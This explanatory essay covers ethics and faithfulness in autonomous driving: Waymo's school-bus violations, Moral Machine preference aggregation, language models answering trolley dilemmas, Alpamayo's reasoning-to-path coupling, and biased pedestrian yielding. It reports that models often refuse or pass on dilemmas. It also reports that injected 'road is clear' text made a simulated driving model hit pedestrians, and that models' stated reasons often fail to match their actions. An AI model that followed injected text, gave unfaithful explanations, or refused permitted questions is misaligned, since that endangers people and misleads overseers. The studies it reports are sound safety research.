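On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Opening one does not mean the agency has found that the remedy failed, though it can lead the agency to demand another recall. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) summarises the filing. NHTSA states that "a majority" of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished updating its cars, but it keeps the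 total confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

"A majority" is hard to interpret without the total number of incidents. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. Suppose, with invented numbers, that NHTSA knew of 20 incidents from those two months and 30 from the eight months of school that followed. Sixty per cent of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen from ten to under four. Even the lower rate would be a poor result, because the rule makes no exception for a driver in a hurry.

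Waymo's reply and NHTSA's statement can both be true, because most of the later incidents may have happened before the end of March. But a lack of citations since then doesn't prove that there were no violations. In Austin, a citation requires a camera on the bus to record the car, a contractor's staff to select the footage, and a police officer to agree that it shows an offence. Schools were also closed for part of the period since March.

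### Why a car would stop and then pass

The simplest explanation is that the car fails to recognise the bus or misreads its signals. This could account for cars that hardly slowed. It less obviously explains cars that stopped, since something had led them to stop, but a car might detect the signals and then lose them. The question sent to Michigan on January 12 suggests that the software was uncertain about what it had detected. Waymo also worked with the Austin district to record different light patterns and conditions, which would make sense if the software had trouble with some patterns.

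Waymo gives another explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. In August 2025, the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With this method, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle and moved off to clear the way.

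This condition for moving off is badly specified. The car had two instructions, to wait for the bus and to avoid obstructing it, and the software let the second override the first. Waymo's account uses the word "reasoned" for this step. A person who knew why the bus had stopped could hardly reason that way, because a bus driver who is letting children off is not trying to go anywhere. The fix gave waiting for the bus's signals priority over getting out of another vehicle's way.

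The fault probably does not explain all the violations. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, dated from September 25 to November 14, but Austin alone had documented 19 violations by November 20. The two counts may use different criteria, but Waymo's engineers found the fault while studying an increase in such events, so some had happened before the increase. The November release also contained other changes to how the cars behave around school buses.

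The remaining possibility is that the car obeys the signals without representing the children they protect. Its software may include the bus, its lights and a rule about when to wait, but not predict that a child might come round the front of the bus. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin district, told School Transportation News that the cars treat a school bus like a stop sign. A car would behave this way if it checked for people it could detect and then drove on.

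Waymo's defence of its cars does not rule this out. The company points out that no collisions occurred and that the sensors for detecting vulnerable road users were working normally as the cars drove past. This is reassuring about children in plain view, but the law mainly protects children the sensors cannot detect. Children were visible in only seven of at least 22 Austin recordings, according to The Independent. In the others, a car that responded only to visible people would have had no reason to wait.

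These explanations can be true together. A car that gave real probability to a hidden child would have had a second reason to stay where it was, even when a faulty rule told it to move. Different evidence would support each one:

| Explanation | What the car's records would contain | What would happen on a test track |
|---|---|---|
| Misperception | The wrong label for the bus, or signals marked as off | The car fails in glare or with unusual lights, and waits if engineers supply the right label |
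| Bad condition for moving off | The right label and active signals, with another instruction overriding the stop | The car fails when it seems to be blocking someone, even in perfect light |
| No representation of the children | No forecast of anyone emerging from in front of the bus | The car waits for working signals, but passes at normal speed if the lights are broken and children are getting off |

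Federal investigators have asked for much of this evidence. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to explain how a car or a remote agent decides that it may proceed past a stopped bus. It also required video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users, with extra views of perception and planning where needed to explain the decision. These records should show whether the car misread a signal or followed a bad rule for moving off. They would also show whether it failed to predict that hidden children might appear, but only if someone checked for this, since a car can obey the law without making that prediction.

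On the public evidence, the bad condition is the best-supported explanation for the autumn 2025 incidents, because Waymo traced them to a specific release and feature. The causes of the later incidents are still unclear. No published evidence establishes whether the cars represent children hidden around a bus, and even if they do, they may not understand why those children matter.

### People who know the reason and pass anyway

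Human drivers pass stopped school buses in large numbers. According to School Transportation News, the Austin school district had 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year before it put cameras on its buses in 2024, and it now has a little over 7,000. Nearly all of these drivers presumably know that children get on and off school buses. They may be impatient, distracted, or unsure whether the rule applies on a wide road. A violation is therefore weak evidence that a driver, human or automated, does not understand the rule's purpose.

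The district's police accept that 24 Waymo violations are few compared with 7,000. But in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Assistant Chief Travis Pickford points out that about 98% of the people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. He means that people learn from the penalty and Waymo did not. The comparison is partly unfair to Waymo, because a fleet meets far more buses than any single driver, and many of those people may not have met another bus that term. But it is fair to expect one correction to reach every car in the fleet, because they all run the same software.

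A better measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country. If, hypothetically, its Austin cars had met 5,000 stopped buses by mid-January, 24 violations would be about one in 200. To compare that rate with human drivers', we would also need to know how often people meet a stopped bus and wait, but the district's cameras are there to record the drivers who don't. NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, which would help establish the rate for Waymo's cars but not for human drivers.

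A rule's purpose matters most in cases its wording doesn't cover. If a bus's lights fail while children are getting off, a driver who knows what the lights are for will wait anyway. Engineers can add broken lights, and any other case they think of, to the car's instructions, and the car may then obey more reliably than people do. On January 12, a human agent was available to supply whatever the software lacked, but the agent was asked whether the signals were active, not whether children might be about to cross.

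## Taking priorities from surveys of human choices

Traffic law requires a car to wait for a school bus, but it doesn't specify whether a risk to a child should count for more than the same risk to an adult, or by how much. Some researchers propose getting such priorities from the public. They ask people to choose between outcomes, estimate the preferences behind the choices, and turn those preferences into a rule for the car.

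### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the MIT Media Lab and elsewhere launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyses 39.61 million decisions that people in 233 countries and territories made on the site.

Each visitor saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. The visitor answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of two pictures. Each group had one to five characters from a set of 20, which included a baby in a stroller, a girl, an old man, an executive, a homeless person and a dog.

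Visitors played sessions of 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other twelve tested six attributes, with two dilemmas each for species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. In all of these, the software also varied who would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This made nine attributes in total and about 26 million possible dilemmas.

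The random variation lets researchers separate one preference from another. If the old people in the pictures had always crossed on a red signal, nobody could tell whether visitors were choosing against their age or their jaywalking. Awad and colleagues measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities, called the average marginal component effect. For age, this was the probability of sparing young characters minus that of sparing elderly ones, averaged over all the other attributes, and it came to 0.49. Since one of the two groups had to die, visitors must have spared the younger group about three times in four.

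Respondents' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. They spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman most often, and were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a lone girl than a lone adult man or woman. Old people ranked near the bottom, just above the dog. A designer who wanted to protect vulnerable road users could therefore follow these preferences only in part, because children and older people are both vulnerable but respondents favoured only the children.

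Respondents to the Moral Machine survey moderately preferred to spare people who crossed legally, and weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers. The weak preference for pedestrians offers little support for giving them a large social weight, but it may be a result of how the dilemmas were designed. Passengers were as certain to die as pedestrians, so respondents had no reason to favour pedestrians for being more fragile.

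Awad and colleagues also compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America and some countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. The preferences for sparing pedestrians and people crossing legally were about equally strong in all three, although people in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare jaywalkers. Among the 492,921 people who completed an optional questionnaire, age, sex, income, education, politics and religion made little difference to their choices.

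### From millions of choices to one decision

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the Moral Machine's data to build a system that can choose between outcomes. They had 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people, whom they call voters.

The system describes each outcome, x, with 23 numbers. Twenty count the characters of each type, one gives the total number of characters, and the other two record whether they are pedestrians or passengers and whether they are crossing legally. For each voter, the software learns a list of weights, β, with one weight for each number. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results to get a score, β·x. The probability that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is then:

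P(x over z) = Φ(β·x − β·z)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 84%. The software chooses the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

A car in an emergency has no time to run 1.3 million models, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the models' weights in advance. In a new dilemma, the system uses the average weights to score each outcome and picks the one with the highest score. The researchers proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters once the system has this average model, because any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for gaining support would allow the same winner.

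A survey with three imaginary voters shows how this works. The weights are for sparing a person, and a higher score is better:

| Voter | One child | One adult | Crossing against the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.9 | −1.2 |
| Chloe | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

Suppose the car must hit either a child who is crossing against the signal or an adult who is crossing legally. Ana's model scores the child at 0.8 and the adult at 0.6, Chloe's scores them at 0.7 and 0.6, and Ben's scores them at −0.3 and 0.9. The average model scores the child at 0.4 and the adult at 0.7, so the car spares the adult, even though two of the three voters favour the child.

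Ben wins because his weight for the signal is large. The software gives one feature a large weight when a voter's answers follow it consistently. Ben may feel strongly about traffic signals, or he may have used them as a shortcut to finish the game quickly.

Noothigattu and colleagues checked the averaging step on 3,000 test dilemmas. The average model's choice matched the result of a simulated vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two outcomes to choose from, and 95.1% of the time when there were ten. Averaging the models therefore rarely changed the choice, but the test didn't measure whether the models describe the voters accurately or whether the choices are right.

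The individual models are the weak point, because the average voter made only about 14 choices, too few to estimate 23 weights accurately. In a simulation with only 10 features, the learned models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 choices per voter and 92.4% after 100. Later researchers have pooled answers to get around this problem. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats 137 countries as the voters and learns one list of 24 weights for each. This gives much more data per voter, but if every country has an equal vote, a respondent in a small country has far more influence than one in a large country.

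### A ranking without a reason

Suppose the child crossing against the signal is four years old. If asked about her, Ben might say that he penalizes jaywalkers because they choose to take a risk, and that a four-year-old hasn't made that choice. He would then drop his penalty for her. The average penalty would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and the child would win 0.8 to 0.7.

The system still picks the adult. It subtracts the same amount from everyone who crosses against the signal, because it has learned that Ben penalises them but not why. Engineers could add a separate weight for young children who cross illegally, or use a more flexible model that might learn the exception from the data. But the data cannot contain every exception. For example, the Moral Machine had no picture of an adult pushed into the road, though Ben's reason applies to him too.

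The preference for sparing children also doesn't show people's reasons. One respondent may spare a child because she has more years ahead of her, and another because she is helpless. They would make the same choice in the survey but disagree about a frail old man, who is helpless and has few years left. The system encodes a priority that may be close to what the public wants in cases like those in the survey, but it cannot work out when that priority should stop applying.

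### Language models on the same dilemmas

Researchers have also given language models Moral Machine dilemmas, describing the two outcomes in words and asking for "Case 1" or "Case 2". The models weren't controlling a vehicle, so their answers are poor evidence of whether they would yield to a pedestrian in traffic.

Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested 52 models, most of them on 10,000 or 50,000 dilemmas. They used the same measure as Awad and colleagues, so the answers can be compared directly with people's. These are approximate values for most versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

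| Preference | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Young over elderly | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | Above 0.5 |

GPT-4o gave pedestrians much more priority than people did, and gave the young less. Claude 3 Opus favoured passengers instead, at −0.4, as did an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, at −0.7. A later version of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured pedestrians, at 0.7. If a car took its priorities from such a model, a routine software update could reverse them.

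Larger models come closer to the human average, but slowly. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) compared 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and about 1,000 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). He treated the nine preferences as coordinates and measured each model's distance from the human values. A tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21%. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model roughly a thousand times larger. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially among the smaller models. Takemoto found no sign that newer models were closer than older ones of similar size, though nearly all the models dated from 2024 or 2025.

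Takemoto describes the trend as the emergence of "more reliable moral judgment", though he accepts that the human average is not a universal standard. That description is too strong, because a model also scores better on this measure if it copies people's preferences for the fit and the rich. A model could match people exactly on everything else but give no weight to age, sex, fitness or status, much as German law requires. With Ahmad and Takemoto's rounded human values, its distance would be √(0.5² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.6. The closest of their 52 models, a version of GPT-4, also scored 0.6, so a model that refused to discriminate would look no better on this measure than one that did.

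The answers also depend on how researchers set up the question. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) told three older models to answer as particular kinds of people, such as a man, a very religious person or a progressive. Conservative and progressive human respondents made similar choices, but GPT-4o's answers in those two roles were 0.48 apart on the same kind of distance measure. When answering as a progressive, GPT-4o also reversed its usual preference for people of high status. It seems to have reproduced an exaggerated idea of what the two groups think.

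Many models avoid the choice if they can. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models often refused the dilemmas in initial tests because of built-in safety mechanisms. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), six models could pass the decision on, and they did so in 68% to 100% of cases. Avoiding the choice is sensible when a dilemma has no agreed answer, but a car with failed brakes has nobody to pass the decision to. Some of the preferences in these studies therefore appear only when researchers insist on an answer.

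Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, raise a more basic doubt about whether a model's choices follow any ranking at all. If a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C. They tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok on pairs of moral violations unconnected with driving. Each model judged 12 sets of pairs, and only 36 of the 60 sets fitted a single ranking even loosely. Presenting the same pairs in reverse order changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons.

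When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to have an orderly ranking similar to the typical human one. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of the sets of answers that went into the average. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so they might do better if allowed to reason. But the Moral Machine scores for language models are also averages over thousands of dilemmas, and a plausible average could hide choices that change with the order of the options. A car makes one decision at a time, so the individual choices matter more than the average.

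### The dispute over trolley cases

Critics of the Moral Machine often say that real cars almost never face such dilemmas. Awad and colleagues answer that their frequency is hard to estimate, since drivers who die in crashes cannot report a dilemma and survivors may not have noticed one. They add that society needs to agree on a rule beforehand, however rare the cases are. This is a fair argument for having a rule, but it doesn't follow that the rule should come from a survey, or that the same survey answers should guide a car in ordinary driving.

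The dilemmas also assume that the car knows exactly who is in front of it and who will die. Awad and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic and say they needed the assumption to keep the project manageable. It is a serious problem for planners, which work with probabilities. In the earlier example, a car had to choose between a 0.30 risk to a child and a 0.40 risk to an adult. The Moral Machine can show a designer that most people would save a child over an adult when one of them is certain to die. To decide the earlier example, the designer needs to know how much extra risk people would accept for the adult in order to protect the child.

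How often people choose one life over another in a survey doesn't show how much more society values that life. Noothigattu and colleagues point out, about a study of kidney patients, that if people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, society does not necessarily value the young patient nine times as much. Suppose everyone thought that a child's life should count for just 1% more than an adult's. All of them would spare the child, so the survey would show a 100% preference for the child, even though the right social weight for the child's life would be only 1.01 times the adult's.

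Another objection is that a majority can be prejudiced. Moral Machine respondents favoured executives over homeless people and athletes over overweight people, and the preference for high status was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. Noothigattu and colleagues expect averaging to cancel out much of the noise in individual answers. This works for careless clicks, which go in both directions, but not for a prejudice that most voters share, however many of them take part. Designers could delete the features for sex and profession, whose inclusion Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge is contentious, but the designers would then be using their own moral judgement, rather than the survey, to decide which preferences count.

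Awad and colleagues want policymakers to know what the public expects, but they don't think governments should simply obey the survey results, partly because the respondents were volunteers who do not represent their countries. If a law forbids cars to favour children, for example, officials should be ready to explain the rule after a car kills a child. Using the survey this way is much more defensible than building its averages into a planner.

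A Viewpoint article in Communications of the ACM argues that the whole debate has treated a political question as a purely moral one. Its main example is whether a fleet of self-driving cars should make left turns across oncoming traffic. Each turn carries a tiny risk, but across the fleet the risks add up to a significant number of injuries. Driving round the block would avoid them but take longer. People can reasonably disagree about this. Even if a survey found a majority for one answer, someone would still have to show that the majority was entitled to impose it on everyone else, and that the company or government applying it had the authority to do so.

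Societies settle many disagreements by voting, which might answer this objection, but the Moral Machine's visitors did not know they were voting. The site was built to study how people judge these cases, and Noothigattu and colleagues realised later that its data could also be used to automate decisions. They describe a better example from Pittsburgh, where some of them worked with a charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, who knew what they were deciding and had a stake in it. Many answered as many as 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Such a group would be much harder to assemble for a city's streets, where everyone who walks, cycles or drives has a stake.

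The article's own suggestion is to let passengers set some of the driving parameters, which would again leave pedestrians without a say.

The best defence of trolley cases is Patrick Lin's argument that they isolate values. On real streets, age, speed, visibility and lawful crossing vary together, so watching drivers would not have shown as clearly as the Moral Machine did that people favour the young when everything else is equal. But everything else is rarely equal in traffic. A person who would save a child in a crash might still object to a car that moved closer to cyclists all day to give children more room, and researchers would have to ask people about that trade-off to find out.

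### Testing judgements about ordinary driving

Veljko Dubljević, a philosopher at North Carolina State University, thinks researchers should study small decisions, such as whether to drive five miles an hour over the limit or roll through a stop sign, because accidents often begin with them. NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make 'Moral' Decisions?* describes a study, published in June 2025, in which his team validated a way to do this.

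The researchers gave 274 people with advanced degrees in philosophy short descriptions of ordinary traffic situations and asked how morally acceptable the driver's behaviour was. The descriptions varied the three factors in the team's agent-deed-consequence model: the driver's character or intention, whether the driver followed the traffic rules, and what happened as a result. All three affected the judgements. The participants' ethical theories made no detectable difference to how much each factor counted, although one might expect utilitarians to care most about results and deontologists, who stress duties, about rules.

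Dubljević's claim that philosophers of every school "all reached the same conclusions" goes further than the result, since people can give the three factors similar importance on average and still disagree about a particular driver. The importance of one factor also sometimes depended on another. A model that only added up three scores, as the voting system adds up its features, would not capture this.

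The team hopes to use such data to train self-driving cars, and the judgements are about everyday driving. But two of the three factors, the driver's intention and the outcome, are hard to transfer to a machine. A driver who rolls through a stop sign may be rushing an injured child to hospital or showing off to friends, but a car has neither intention. The participants also knew how each situation had turned out, whereas a planner has to choose before the outcome is known. Descriptions that could help set a speed for the street with the parked van would have to vary the car's speed and the chance that a child is hidden there, and leave out whether anyone was hurt.

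## Driving models that learn from human behaviour and explain themselves in words

In traffic, drivers reveal priorities that a survey may miss, for example when they slow down to let someone merge. Engineers can estimate those priorities from recordings of their driving, or train a network to copy it.

### Social value orientation

In psychology, social value orientation is how much a person values other people's welfare compared with their own. Schwarting and colleagues introduced the idea to robotics in 2019 as a way to predict what human drivers will do, according to *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024). The usual formula expresses a person's orientation as an angle, θ:

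utility = cos θ × own reward + sin θ × other's reward

Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian who is waiting to cross. With these invented rewards, the car keeps going at 0° and gives way at 45°:

| Action | Car's reward | Pedestrian's reward | Utility at 0° | Utility at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 10 | 2 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Give way | 7 | 8 | 7 | 10.6 |

At 0° only the car's own reward counts, and at 45° both rewards count equally. The choice changes at about 27°. At 90° only the pedestrian's reward would count. Tolksdorf and colleagues found that a planner that was altruistic in this way put the car in considerable danger. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) describes a car whose designers chose angles between 0° and 90° so that it would yield to a pedestrian when necessary. Dividing the formula by cos θ gives own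 reward + tan θ × other's reward, so choosing an angle is much like choosing a social weight.

The software estimates a human driver's angle from her actions. Suppose she slows for a merging car, losing 2 units of reward while the other driver gains 3. By the formula, she would do this only if tan θ is more than 2/3, so her angle is above 34°. Later, she refuses to slow when she would lose 2 units and another driver would gain 1. Her tan θ must be less than 2, so her angle is below 63°. Real drivers are less consistent than this, so the software has to work with probabilities.

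Schwarting and colleagues used the angle to better predict how drivers behave when lanes merge, according to *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2020). *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) calls the gain in accuracy significant. A car that can tell a cooperative driver from a selfish one can predict sooner whether a gap will stay open.

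*Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) points out a weakness in the method, which assumes that the car has access to other drivers' cost functions. The angle also summarises how someone drives, whatever the motive, so a man who slows down to look for a parking space may get a high angle although he isn't being kind to anyone. Measuring people's angles also doesn't settle which angle a car should have.

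### Copying human drivers

Engineers can train a network to imitate human drivers without writing a formula for what drivers want. They give it recordings of the road together with what the human driver did next, and adjust it until its planned path is close to the driver's. The network can pick up courtesies that nobody listed, such as leaving extra room for a wobbling cyclist.

A network can learn prejudice in the same way, such as the Portland drivers' bias against black pedestrians. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also cites research showing that drivers yielded more to pedestrians who smiled, and that a pedestrian's age and gender affected yielding. If these patterns are in the recordings, a network may learn them because they help it predict what the driver will do.

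A network that learns by copying human drivers can enlarge their biases as well as reproduce them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers stop for 60% of white pedestrians and 40% of black pedestrians at the same crossing. A network that reproduces these proportions keeps the gap at 20 percentage points, but one that always picks the most likely action stops for every white pedestrian and no black pedestrians if race is the only difference it can use.

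Training a network to imitate human drivers also rewards shortcuts. A car's speed over the last two seconds usually predicts its speed over the next two, so a network can match human drivers closely for most of a journey by carrying on as before, but it will do badly when something in the road should make it stop.

### How Alpamayo-R1 produces a reason and a path

In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the chip company NVIDIA describes a driving system that uses a language model. The model takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and, optionally, a navigation instruction, and generates a short explanation that names a driving decision and its causes. In one example, the car is stopping at a junction, and the reasons given are the stop sign and the need to yield to two vehicles in the junction.

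A second network, the decoder, then produces the path. It starts with random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a planned acceleration and curvature for every tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. At each step, it uses the language model's stored calculations for the images, the car's motion and the explanation. The explanation can therefore affect the path, but the images and the motion can also affect it without going through the explanation.

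NVIDIA trained the system on up to 80,000 hours of human driving, and then on 700,000 video segments with written explanations. Human annotators first listed possible causes visible in the two seconds before the driver acted. They then watched the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and wrote a sentence connecting the causes to the action. Models such as GPT-5 produced most of the explanations by a similar procedure. Both the annotators and the models worked from video and motion data, not from the drivers' own accounts, so the system learned to produce plausible reasons for other people's driving.

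Human annotators also discard clips of illegal or unsafe driving, which removes some bad habits. This filtering would probably not remove unequal yielding, because each decision to drive past a waiting pedestrian can look acceptable on its own.

In the last stage of training, the system receives rewards for good explanations, for good paths and for agreement between the two. Another model scores each explanation from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference explanation. The agreement reward is 1 if the path matches the manoeuvre in the text and 0 otherwise. If the text is "slowing because a child may run out" and the car slows, the system receives this reward even if it slowed because of a speed bump. The explanation score might reflect the mistake, but only if the reference gives the right cause.

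NVIDIA reports that in simulation the system left the road 35% less often than a version that produced only paths, and had 25% fewer close encounters. The test used only 75 scenarios, so a few events could change these percentages. Even if the gains are real, they may come more from training on explanations, which could teach a network what to look for, than from the sentence it generates while driving. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that faster models may keep the better driving from this training but lose the connection between reasoning and action.

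### Does the stated reason cause the braking?

A sentence such as "slowing because a child may run out" can correctly report why a car braked even if the sentence has no effect on the car. Someone who pulls a hand away from a hot pan can truthfully say that the heat was the reason, although the explanation came afterwards. An engineer therefore needs to test separately whether removing the child from the scene changes the braking and whether changing the sentence does.

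*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), an early study focused mainly on the written reasoning, reports that removing this reasoning barely changed how well driving models planned, while removing information about the car's motion and route made them much worse. It proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training. But the study compared models trained with different information, so it doesn't establish whether a particular model's path depends on the text it has just generated.

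Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the text in four finished models. They measured how far each edit moved the planned path, beyond the effect of a harmless rewording. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. The percentages below give the effect of each edit as a share of the effect of blanking the cameras:

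| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION | 7% | No effect | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 19% | 18% |

AutoVLA and ORION depend more on having some text than on what the text means. Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's system with more training, responds to the meaning, but much less than to the loss of its cameras.

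The same team then edited objects out of the camera images for three of the models. The new explanations no longer mentioned the missing object, but the planned path did not always match the new explanation. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 generated a reason for moving right around a stopped truck. With the object removed, it generated a reason for moving left but planned almost the same path.

In unedited scenes, Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the side it had named in 71 of 155 cases, which is no better than chance. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 cases on one set of recordings. The Alpamayo result may understate how often its path matched its words, because Manalu and colleagues looked only at where the path ended. If a car moves left around a truck as described, its path could still be counted as contradicting the model's words when the car then returns to its lane or the road bends right.

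#### False reasons in simulation

In *VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced driving models' reasoning with other text in a simulator. The model ORION's own reasoning agreed with its actions more often than the other models' did. However, when the researchers took a passage that made ORION slow down and shuffled its words into nonsense, the nonsense slowed it by almost the same amount. Repeating the single word "depicts" slowed it nearly twice as much. ORION's text and path seem to agree because both depend on the same images, so their agreement is poor evidence that the meaning of the text influences the path.

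Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to what the words meant. Text about a pedestrian made it slow down on an empty road, and after 5.9 seconds it had travelled about 15 metres less than usual. The researchers then placed obstacles in the simulated road. With its own reasoning, the car stopped every time. When the researchers repeatedly inserted a statement that the road was clear, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it still stopped for a car blocking the lane.

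A strong connection between words and driving is informative, but it is also dangerous if false text can make a car hit someone. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since a model that ignores its text is safe from mistakes in the text but gives explanations nobody can rely on. They also caution that the effects on Alpamayo are probably upper limits, because NVIDIA trained it on real roads and the simulator's unfamiliar images may have made it depend more on words.

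#### Seeing an obstacle without stopping for it

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that words influenced the same model's braking much less. In simulations with stationary obstacles in the car's lane, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal representation whether an obstacle was there, but 58% of the planned paths still ran into it. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed its planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and swapping the explanation had a smaller effect than either.

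In another test, the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane. The share of explanations in which the model said to stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Alpamayo hit the car ahead in 13 of 24 scenes where that car stopped and Alpamayo had to brake to avoid it. It hit none after the researchers gave the decoder the obstacle's exact position and steered it away from paths that went too far, which shows that the decoder could already plan a stop.

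The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, the text about a pedestrian shortened the distance the model planned to travel in the next two seconds by an average of 0.35 metres. Steady braking of less than 0.2 m/s² would do that, compared with about 7 m/s² for firm braking. But if the model relies on its recent speed when planning, each slight reduction would lower the starting speed for the next plan. These small effects could add up on an empty road, yet still be far too weak to stop the car for an obstacle a few metres away.

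Cercola and colleagues used only simulated hazards because recordings contain very few cases of a moving car that must brake for something stationary in its lane. People usually slow down well before that point. The shortage of such cases is also a likely reason why a model trained by imitation would handle them badly.

When Alpamayo 1.5 explains its braking by mentioning a child, the child may have affected the braking, but the explanation may leave out the car's recent speed, which may matter more. Developers are trying to tie these explanations more closely to the driving. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes training a driving model with one reward for an accurate path and another for reasoning that a separate model judges to be faithful.

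### Testing who a model stops for

Yoldas and colleagues built a benchmark called FairYield to check whether general-purpose language models treat pedestrians equally when asked whether a car should stop. It has one test for text-only models and another for models that also take images.

The "All Else Being Equal" test uses 3,157 written traffic scenes based on photographs of pedestrians about to cross. The researchers removed any mention of gender, then added one personal characteristic, such as "elderly" or "wheelchair user", or sometimes two. Because the rest of the scene stays the same, any change in the answer must come from the added words.

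Photographs that differ only in the pedestrian are harder to make, so the "Self-Consistency" test relies on the model's own judgements. The researchers first ask the model whether the pedestrian intends to cross and whether the car must stop for the person to cross safely, and keep the images for which it answers yes. They then ask separately whether the car should stop and what the pedestrian's age, ethnicity and other characteristics are, and compare the answers.

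These are some of the main results:

| Model | Test | Typical stopping rate | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | Text | 70% | Paralysed people 10%; women 61%, against 92% with no gender given |
| Llama-3.1 | Text | Nearly 100% | Paralysed people 95%; other disability descriptions at least 99.6% |
| Mistral | Text | Nearly 100% | Women 98%, men 97%; lower for several age and disability groups |
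| GPT-4o | Text | Nearly 100% | Jewish people about half a point above Muslims, Christians and Sikhs |
| Qwen-3-VL | Images | 30% | Women 35%, men 28% |
| SPHINX | Images | 15% | Black people 20%, white people 10% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | Images | 8% | Fair white skin 7%, dark skin 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Images | 1% | Indian people 50%, most other ethnicities below 4% |

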